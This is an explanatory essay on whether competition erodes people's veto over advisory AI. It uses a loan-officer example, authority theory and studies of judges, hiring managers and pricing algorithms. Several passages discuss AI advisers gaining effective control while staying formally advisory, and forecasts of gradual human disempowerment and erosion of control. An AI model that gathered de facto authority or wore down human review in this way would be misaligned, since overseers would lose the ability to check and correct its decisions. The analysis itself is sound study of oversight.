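# Competitive pressure to follow AI advice that people are free to refuse

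## Advice, autonomy and the right to refuse

Many organisations use AI systems that give advice and leave the decision to a person. Banks use them to score borrowers, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and investment firms to forecast prices. Writers on AI safety have often counted the right to refuse this advice as a safeguard, since a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. Competition may make this safeguard much weaker. If the advice usually beats a person's own judgement, anyone who refuses it may lose money, rank or customers to rivals who follow it.

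Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a $60,000 loan to open a second shop. The bank's credit model puts the chance of default at 9%, above the bank's 7% cut-off, so the loan officer's screen reads "decline". The officer knows that the bakery signed a supply contract with a supermarket last week, which is not yet in the model's data. She can decline the loan or approve it anyway.

The credit model is an *advisory AI*, which recommends, scores or predicts but takes no action itself. If the bank let it send rejection letters with nobody approving them, it would have *autonomy*, meaning permission to act without a person approving each action. The officer has a *veto*, the right to refuse the recommendation before it takes effect. Approving the bakery would be an *override*, a use of the veto to decide differently from the advice. Her *override rate* is the share of recommendations that she overrides,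 and her *reliance* is the share of her decisions that currently follow the advice.

Suppose she declines. She may have read the accounts and judged the supermarket contract too thin. That would be an *independent review*, a check close enough that it could have caught a wrong recommendation. Or she may have glanced at the screen and clicked. That would be *deference*, acting on the advice without an independent judgement that could have led to refusal. The bank's records will probably look the same either way. One source of deference is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Another may be *competitive pressure*, the loss of profit, rank, customers or survival faced by those who decide worse or more slowly than their rivals.

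A veto can also be easy or awkward to use. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling the same recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and staff must justify overriding them. The loan officer could refuse under either arrangement, but under the second she would have to justify each refusal.

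### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of this situation before anyone applied it to AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right. They observed that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

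Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates possible projects and proposes one. At the start, neither knows which projects are good. The agent learns all the payoffs with probability e and the principal learns them with probability E, and a higher probability takes more effort. The principal's best project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

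An informed principal chooses her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed one accepts the proposal, because some projects on the list would do her real damage and αB is better than a blind pick. Her expected payoff is therefore

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. With probability (1 − E)e the agent in effect makes the decision, although the right to make it never moved. The principal keeps checking until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit:

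g′(E) = (1 − αe)·B

The right-hand side shrinks as the adviser improves. If the adviser is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and has interests that agree only loosely with the principal's (α = 0.6), extra checking is worth 0.7B. If e rises to 0.95 and α to 0.9, it is worth 0.145B, about a fifth as much. In this basic version, the principal therefore has good reason to check a good adviser with similar interests less, even without laziness, bias or a rival. Evidence that people accept advice with little scrutiny is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that competition made them do it.

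Aghion and Tirole then added overload and urgency to their model. A principal with many subordinates spreads her attention over all of them, so more proposals get past her unexamined. To model urgency, they assumed that she can investigate a proposal only after it arrives, and that the product earns money only until a superior substitute reaches the market. If that date is close enough, she accepts the proposal without checking it. Competition can therefore lead her to skip the check by bringing that date closer.

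The agent in this theory is a person with private interests, such as perks or a career. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points to the vendor as the source of the equivalent in software. Companies that sell language models fine-tune them towards chosen values such as safety and honesty, and the organisations that buy the advice cannot undo that training. Park's experiments included a comparison of one open model before and after fine-tuning, and the tuned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. Park argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the terms of the 1997 model, α is below 1 and the principal has little power to raise it.

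### Oracles, tools and the person who decides

AI safety writers asked whether a very capable AI would be safe if it could only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, defined an *Oracle AI* as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

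Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful about what he called *tool AI*. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which was part of a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the risks of advanced AI. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would maximise some parameter given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

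Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. Discussions of oracles, as he read them, imagined a confined AI with its own goals, whereas a tool would have no goals to confine. Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, nevertheless classed the proposal as a kind of planning oracle. In both designs, a person decides whether to act on the answer, and this matters more for the right to refuse than the dispute does. Google Maps is also a very easy case, because a driver can often judge a route at a glance, a bad refusal wastes only a few minutes, and no other driver gains much from the mistake.

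Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop unsafe launches. His reply addresses the worry about people who give an AI the power to act, but not the case in which everyone keeps the AI as a tool and stops refusing its advice.

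In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling very capable AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discussed this problem under the heading "Oracles will become authorities". They wrote that even with humans technically in the loop, people might lack the "time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence, or confidence to verify the advice". They took their examples from earlier writers, one of whom warned that doctors could come to act automatically on the recommendations of APACHE, a medical expert system. Another example was officials who follow procedure to the letter because it protects them from blame. A third was robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have learned to trust such a robot are arguably already carrying out its orders, so their role is a formality that arming the robot would remove.

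These examples make the danger plausible, but none of them includes data on how often people followed or refused the advice. The warning about APACHE is a forecast, and the point about officials is an analogy. The examples do illustrate that people can stop using a veto for several unrelated reasons. An officer may lack the confidence to contradict the score even with ample time to review it, or may have too many files left to clear that day.

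Sotala's later blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) put more weight on the AI's record, arguing that people would be especially unlikely to verify advice once the system had worked for a while and earned a reputation as trustworthy. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) called this idea "confined but effectively in control" and listed it among the ways an AI might achieve autonomy. The example was an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

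Sotala lists "economic or competitive reasons" under voluntary release, the branch in which owners deliberately set an AI free to act. The AI adviser whom nobody contradicts belongs to a separate branch, where the pressure comes from inside the firm. Employees there stay silent because they fear for their jobs, which could happen without any rival company. The claim that competition also makes the right to refuse advice ineffective combines the two branches. One of Sotala's sample scenarios comes close to this, since in it Google grows more powerful by following a strategic adviser. But Google is already dominant in that scenario, which does not depend on pressure from a competitor.

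### Adopting, deferring and handing over

People who argue about advisory AI often don't distinguish between adopting its advice, deferring to it, and handing over the power to act. Each can happen without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Adoption is the easiest to establish, because purchase records and usage figures show whether an organisation has brought in the system. Reliance is how often decisions match the system's recommendations. Neither measure shows how people would treat a recommendation they had reason to doubt, or whether they will still follow the advice in two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. This may be partly because judges lose no customers by doing so, but the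 finding alone cannot establish that.

Establishing whether people defer to advice requires knowing what they do when it is wrong. Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are mistakes. An officer who reviews every file perfectly overrides 20 of them, a rate of 2%. An officer who overrides 20 files at random has the same rate but catches only 0.4 mistakes on average. Override rates therefore need to be reported alongside outcomes, or combined with experiments that keep the case file fixed and change only the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole saw a related problem with counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, because a subordinate who expects a refusal never makes the proposal.

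People can follow AI advice too often or too rarely. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a paradox in the usual arrangement, which preserves a person's final say but weakens their ability to use it well. It also finds that people who disagree with correct AI advice adopt it too rarely. More overriding is therefore not always better, and a low override rate might mean that an officer has learned when the model is right. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) raises the question of whether the human has the time, information, incentives and cognitive engagement needed to contest the output. Competitive pressure would mainly affect time and incentives. To attribute deference to this pressure, one would want to see people check advice less, or suppress more doubts, where rivals punish a slow or mistaken refusal than where they do not.

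Whether people have handed over the power to act depends on what the system's settings and the organisation's rules permit. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who must endorse the output before it takes effect, from a human *on the loop*, who can stop a process that otherwise runs without them. A mandatory sign-off puts a human in the loop, however routine it has become. So a loan officer who clicks "decline" all day without reading still holds formal authority, and the credit model still has no autonomy, even if it has nearly all the real authority. The law does not always draw the line in the same place. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

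Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. Records of changed permissions would be stronger evidence of such a move than these expectations. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew, a motive that would apply even in a firm with no competitors. In a defence-surveillance case from the same interviews, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out a move to on-the-loop oversight however capable the system becomes.

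## How to tell whether a veto still works

Software usually logs each override, so the override rate is the easiest evidence for an organisation to get about its veto. But a low rate can result from either careful or careless review, as with the two loan officers who each overrode 2% of their files. A high rate is also ambiguous, since experts who override 40% of recommendations could be correcting a poor model or adding noise to a good one. Doctors dismiss many automated drug alerts, for example, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the alerts or the doctors are at fault. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight.

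The override rate can also change while the quality of decisions stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They soon went back to their usual habits, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A large change in the advice can also have little effect on the override rate. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a risk tool that US immigration officers used in detention decisions. The tool stopped recommending release in June 2017 and so recommended detention far more often, yet officers became only slightly more likely to override it.

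### Whether overrides do more good than harm

A better question is whether overrides improve decisions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, counts oversight as meaningful only if it does. For a choice between two options, a short formula covers the main considerations. Suppose that the advice is right a share a of the time, and that a person overturns a share s of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice. Let G be the gain from rescuing a wrong recommendation and L the loss from spoiling a right one. The person's overrides add value only if

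(1 − a)·s·G > a·f·L

The left-hand side is the average gain per decision and the right-hand side is the average loss. Take a loan officer with s = 0.6 and f = 0.03, who catches most mistakes and seldom spoils good advice, and suppose that the stakes are equal (G = L). Over 1,000 decisions, her results depend heavily on the quality of the model:

| Advice right | Wrong recommendations | Rescued | Spoiled | Override rate | G/L needed to break even |
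| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 8.7% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 5.9% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 3.6% | 4.95 |

When the model is right 95% of the time, her veto is barely worth having. At 99%, it does harm unless catching a mistake does about five times as much good as overriding a good recommendation does harm. Her skill hasn't changed, but the better model leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more good recommendations to override wrongly. If both outcomes matter equally, she breaks even when the model's accuracy is a = s/(s + f), or about 95.2%, where s is the share of its mistakes she catches and f is the share of its good recommendations she overrides. The formula leaves out the cost of her time, which the bank pays whether or not she overrides anything.

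The officer could respond to the better model by demanding stronger evidence before she refuses its advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell wrong advice from right, written d′, from the amount of evidence they require before acting. In the theory's simplest version, d′ = z(s) − z(f), where s is the share of wrong advice the person refuses, f is the share of right advice they refuse, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The officer's d′ is about 2.1. If she keeps that ability and sets her evidence threshold at the best level for a 99% accurate model, she will correct about 1.4 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and overturn about 0.6 right ones.

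Her veto then adds value again, but the gain is less than one decision in 1,000, which may not cover her salary. She overrides about two recommendations in 1,000, so her record looks almost the same as that of a colleague who has stopped reading the files.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because these figures don't show where people set their threshold. A change of threshold can easily be mistaken for an improvement. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, found an example in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who tested several ways to make people rely less on an AI's predictions about students. Whatever made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Regulation could have a similar effect. *Automation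 Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the EU's rules on oversight name automation bias but not the opposite error, and so may encourage companies to design systems that people correct too much. In the formula, that would raise f along with s.

Published averages allow a rough estimate of both numbers. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People whose own answer conflicted with correct advice switched to it in only 34% of cases. When their own answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 80% of cases. Adjusting for how often people disagreed with the AI gives s ≈ 0.45 and f ≈ 0.18, or about 104 rescues and 139 spoiled decisions per 1,000. If both kinds of decision matter equally, refusals did slightly more harm than good on average. That average covers dermatologists as well as online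 workers judging hotel reviews, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

### Evidence from hiring and the courts

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The study measured the quality of hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and firms spent the first weeks on paid training. Workers stayed about 25% longer where firms had adopted the test.

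Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They calculated an exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number possible with that applicant pool. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, the average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

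To check whether managers who made more exceptions had weaker green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month with those the manager hired first. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, although this estimate is noisy. When the manager had first chosen a red, passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the red, and passed-over greens about 14% longer. Exceptions did not seem to lead to higher output per hour either, among the quarter of hires for whom it was measured. The biggest weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would appear to have made exceptions. However, the result held in pools with at least as many greens as vacancies.

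These firms bore the cost of high turnover, but their managers still often overruled the test, possibly because they were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired. A firm's loss puts pressure on the person with the veto only if that person bears some of it.

Bail decisions in the city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) allow a more exact comparison, because the law there gives judges a single aim. They should release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

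Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They extrapolated from the differences between judges how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given risk score were released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge could do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not merely by being more lenient.

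On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. This is probably the strongest evidence against using the override rate as a measure, since a court could not have told the two groups apart from its logs alone.

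*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia close to the scores at which an algorithm's recommended level of supervision changes. Officers departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of them. Reoffending fell when they chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, and did not change significantly when they chose lighter supervision. These results seem to favour human judgement, but they do not show that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone.

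More recent evidence is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial and found that the algorithm alone made more classification errors than judges alone, so frequent refusal may have been sensible there. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on such tools. In one study they cite, a tool's influence shrank over time, as happened in Kentucky. None of these judges had rivals, so we can infer little from this evidence about what a bank or a trading firm would do.

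### When an inaccurate veto is worth keeping

Someone with a poor average record may still have information that the model lacks, like the loan officer who has heard about the bakery's supermarket contract. The best bail judges appear to have used such information well. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the inputs that the original algorithm used. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that they used information beyond those inputs. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also tended to detain more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

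Leaving the veto only with the skilled 10% would require identifying them reliably. The judges in this study averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to do that. Most employers will have less data, so they might do better to apply the value test to types of case, for example by encouraging overrides only where the officer can name a relevant fact that the model lacks.

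People also refuse advice because they care about something the model was not built to predict, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted-payoff problem. A sentencing judge may weigh deterrence and just punishment as well as the risk of reoffending, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be a reasonable choice made for other reasons. In such cases the share of advice that is right, a, depends on what the decision is meant to achieve. But this argument can excuse too much, because a veto lets people act on any values they hold, including ones the law forbids. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool to be more lenient on grounds such as age and employment, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than it implied.

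In theory, the strongest argument for keeping a veto is that it can prevent rare disasters. Over 10,000 decisions with a 99% accurate model, the loan officer corrects 60 wrong recommendations but overrules 297 right ones, so her veto adds 237 mistakes overall. Suppose that one of the model's 100 wrong recommendations would do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If she has her usual 60% chance of catching it, that is worth preventing about 600 ordinary mistakes on average, and her veto is easily worth keeping. It would break even if she caught that error only 24% of the time.

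It is doubtful that she could manage even 24%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites earlier research in which people searching for something became worse at finding it when it was rare. The EDPS accepts that people are essential in situations that designers did not foresee, but only if they have time to react and an interface that helps them to intervene. Its example is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A long record of accurate advice is weak evidence about conditions that the record doesn't contain, which is a good reason to want a person there, though that person may not notice the problem in time.

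### Measuring independent review

To apply the value test, an organisation has to estimate a, s and f. Even a is harder to estimate than vendors' accuracy figures suggest. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* recommends collecting about 3/q audits without an error before dropping review for a type of task, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 1%, that means about 300 clean audits.

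Asking people to record their own decision before they see the advice helps measure s and f. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this design with workers who had an AI adviser that was right 85% of the time. When a worker sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether it changed their mind, but recording their answer beforehand makes any switch visible. A bank could ask its officers to enter "approve" or "decline" before the model's score appears, perhaps on a random sample of files to save time. The result would somewhat overstate how independently officers usually decide, because the procedure forces an officer to form a judgement she might otherwise skip, and she knows that someone is keeping track.

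Planted errors test whether people notice bad advice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts rated 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, leaving 26 usable errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. If the experts had overridden the AI whenever they disagreed, they would have added value only if its advice was right less than about 81% of the time, assuming that overriding correct advice does as much harm as overriding wrong advice does good.

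Spotting the AI's errors had little effect on whether the experts changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. A test that recorded only whether they spotted the errors would have overstated how well they used their veto to separate good advice from bad.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Dong and colleagues left out any errors that experts could not verify from the video itself, but a real credit model may be wrong because of a fact that isn't in the file. Anyone planting errors in a live system would also need a reliable way to withdraw each one before it affected a customer.

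Time and effort per case are easier to measure. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers of AI-drafted briefs were told that either 3% or 30% of drafts contained an error. The true figure was 30%. When reviewers were told 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup of the underlying data, and 22.5% of briefs reached the client with a wrong number. When they were told 30%, every review included a lookup and no wrong number reached the client. Across the whole experiment, reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the error always corrected it. Errors got through because reviewers hadn't looked up the relevant data, which a log of opened files could reveal.

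Spending longer on a case does not guarantee a better decision. Rastogi and colleagues asked people to judge predictions about students, some of which the researchers had deliberately reversed, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds for each. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, but Collins points out that the effect was barely significant and the researchers did not report overall accuracy. Decision time is more useful for ruling out independent review. If a loan file takes four minutes to read and an officer typically decides in 15 seconds, she is not reviewing it independently, whatever her override rate.

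Organisations can also trace the mistakes that reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for samples of AI-generated research work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects were found. This method has the advantage of using real errors, but it works only where errors eventually surface. A bank will find out if the officer approves a bad loan, but if she wrongly declines the bakery, nobody will learn that it would have repaid.

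## The argument that rivalry forces deference

Loan officers might stop reading files because they are tired, badly paid or convinced that the credit model is right. According to the argument from competition, they would have to stop anyway, because a bank that lets them read every file will lose business to one that doesn't. The argument has four premises:

1. The advice is better than people's own judgement at whatever customers, investors or opponents reward.
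2. Independent review takes time or makes decisions less accurate.
3. Rivals are free to drop it.
4. A firm that falls behind loses a lot, and quickly.

If all four hold, people can still veto the advice, but firms that keep reviewing it must either copy the ones that simply follow it or go out of business.

This reasoning predates AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that the future is too uncertain for managers to know how to maximise profit, and that economists don't need to assume they do. Firms that make money survive, whether through skill or luck, and the others copy whatever the successful ones seem to be doing. So review of files will become rarer as long as banks that do less of it earn more and others imitate them, even if no manager concludes that it is a waste of time.

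In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. A bank that reviews every file can therefore survive as long as it stays profitable, and it is in little danger if all its rivals review theirs too.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resources, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. They think decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those who don't. They also expect the pressure to grow. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect AI to take over,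 which would presumably leave fewer people able to check the advice.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, in a passage called "Erosion of Control". They write that competitors who rely on AI to guide decisions will outpace those who refuse. In their account, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, then run whole departments and supply chains. By then people have lost the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off costs too much. They describe people surrendering authority without intending to, through small decisions that each save time or money.

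Neither passage includes data on firms that lost out because they kept reviewing AI advice. Both also move quickly from relying on advice to giving AI the power to act, although a firm could rely on AI advice for years without letting AI act. They are best read as forecasts, and their premises need checking separately.

### A game between two banks

Whether this pressure exists, and whether it does any harm, depends partly on what happens when every firm gives in to it. Imagine two banks that each choose between reviewing a credit model's advice and simply following it. If both review, each earns 10. If only one follows, it earns 13, because it answers applicants faster and takes customers from the other. The remaining payoffs could take several forms, including these three:

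| Version | Lone reviewer earns | Two followers earn | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap | 6 | 8 each | Both follow, and both lose by it |
| Improvement | 6 | 12 each | Both follow, and both gain |
| Crowding | 7 | 5 each | Some follow and some review |

In the trap, a bank whose rival reviews the AI's advice earns 13 by following the advice and 10 by reviewing it. If the rival follows the advice, the bank earns 8 by following and 6 by reviewing. Each bank therefore earns more by following, whatever its rival does, so both follow and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each if both had reviewed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It could arise if faster answers only move customers from one bank to the other while both banks make more bad loans.

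In the improvement version, the banks make the same choices for the same reasons but end up with 12 each, perhaps because following saves a lot of staff time, for instance, or leads to better loans. A bank that insisted on reviewing would still fall to 6, as in the trap. So we cannot tell whether competition has made firms worse off from evidence that refusing is expensive or that every firm has stopped doing it. Asking whether the firms would welcome a rule that made everyone review would be more informative, because the rule would earn each bank 2 more in the trap and 2 less in the improvement version. Neither answer would settle whether borrowers like the bakery are better off, because the payoffs count only the banks' profits.

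Crowding works differently. A bank still gains by following if its rival reviews (13 against 10), but if its rival follows, it does better to review (7 against 5). Let p be the probability that the rival follows. The bank's expected earnings are

reviewing: 10(1 − p) + 7p = 10 − 3p

following: 13(1 − p) + 5p = 13 − 8p

These are equal when p = 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, each bank follows with a probability of 60% and earns 8.2 on average. The same result can describe a large industry in which 60% of banks follow and 40% review. If more banks started following, reviewing would become more profitable and some would switch back, so rivalry would preserve some independent review. Payoffs might work this way if shared advice leads every bank to pursue the same borrowers, much as similar trading models can lead investors into the same trades.

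The banks could escape even the trap if they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps reviewing until the other stops, and then follows the AI's advice for good. A bank that stops first gains 3 that year and loses 2 in every later year, so stopping isn't worthwhile if it values each year's profit at 60% or more of the previous year's. But each bank would need to know whether its rival was still reviewing. A bank can barely tell from its own records whether its officers read the files, so it is unlikely to know this about a competitor.

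### Weak points in the premises

A bank that follows all of its model's advice should be compared with one that follows most of it and overrides it when an officer has information the model lacks. Good advice alone doesn't ensure that the second bank will lose. But as the loan officer's example showed, the same person's overrides can help with a weaker model and do harm with a very accurate one. The premise that refusing advice is a losing strategy therefore becomes more plausible as models improve. It is less plausible where customers also care about something the model doesn't predict, such as getting an explanation when they are denied a loan.

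Review costs much more, relative to what a loan earns, when the loan is small. Suppose the bakery's $60,000 loan would earn the bank $1,800 a year, and half an hour of an officer's time costs $40. A rival that skipped the review and passed on the whole saving could lower the bakery's interest rate by about 0.07 percentage points for one year, which would probably not win its business. On a $500 loan that earns $15 a year, the same review would cost more than two years' income. Competition should therefore put much more pressure on review where decisions are small and numerous. Even then, a bank could limit the cost by reviewing only the files close to its cut-off.

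Rivals may not be free to drop review, since regulators or insurers can require a person to sign off on each decision. But a person can sign in a second without reviewing the decision, so such a rule is better at stopping rivals from abolishing the veto than from neglecting it.

The weakest premise is probably that firms that lag behind suffer large and prompt losses. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a survey of research, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom, and that these differences tend to persist from year to year. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Bloom and Van Reenen scored the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the US and Europe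 and found a long tail of very badly run firms. If a factory can survive while making little more than half as much as a leading competitor from the same inputs, a bank whose staff still read the loan files can probably survive too.

The same research also partly supports Alchian. Bloom and Van Reenen found that better-managed firms were more likely to survive, and that bad management was more common where competition was weak. So selection seems to work, but slowly, at least in manufacturing. It could be much faster in a market where the quickest firm takes all the business.

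Luck slows it down further. Suppose that following adds 1 percentage point to a bank's annual return, and that luck typically moves each bank's return by 5 points in either direction. After one year, a follower would have only a 56% chance of being ahead of an otherwise identical reviewer. After 25 years, the chance would still be only 76%. (This treats the 5 points as one standard deviation and assumes that each bank's luck is independent from year to year.)

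Deference could spread much faster through imitation than through bankruptcy. If a bank cuts back on review and then has a good year, other banks may copy it even if the good year was luck. Firms might therefore start deferring because they believe rivals would otherwise leave them behind, whether or not that is true.

### Experiments with advice and rivals

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested how people use a pricing algorithm when they have a competitor. Their 300 participants, at laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, each ran one of two firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers. In every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheaper firm got all the customers, and the firms split the customers equally if their prices matched. No customer would pay more than 4. Participants played in five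 markets, usually against a different opponent in each, and every market had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

The algorithm had learned to keep prices high by trial and error, playing against other algorithms. It starts by charging 4, which earns each firm 120 a round if both charge it. If the opponent undercuts, the algorithm charges 1 until both firms have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. An opponent who charges 3 earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the next, for a total of 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 in both rounds.

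A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand their pricing to the algorithm for a whole market, with no way of overruling it. The rest could ask for its recommendations and enter a different price whenever they liked. Before choosing, people in the two groups with access to the algorithm saw average profits from an earlier experiment:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival does not |
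| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant uses it | 2,120 | 1,190 |
| Participant does not | 1,577 | 1,313 |

On these figures, using the algorithm is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also uses it is above about 18%, so the case for adopting it was strong.

Many participants adopted the algorithm, but fewer did as they gained experience. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the markets. Among people who could override the algorithm, adoption fell from 86% in the first market to 77% in the fifth. Among those who had to hand over control, it fell from 70% to 47%. Being able to override the algorithm therefore made people more willing to take its advice, which fits earlier findings from tasks without competitors.

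Participants also rejected the advice often. When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, between 50% and 79% of choices followed it, depending on the market. When it recommended 1, participants charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. Both kinds of override kept prices down. Undercutting a price of 4 set off a spell of low-price recommendations, and refusing to charge 1 prolonged it, because the spell ended only once both firms charged 1. After the first such spell, 63% of participants ignored the advice to go back to 4.

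The average market price, meaning the lower of the two firms' prices, moved as follows:

| | First market | Fifth market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Recommendations with a veto | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |

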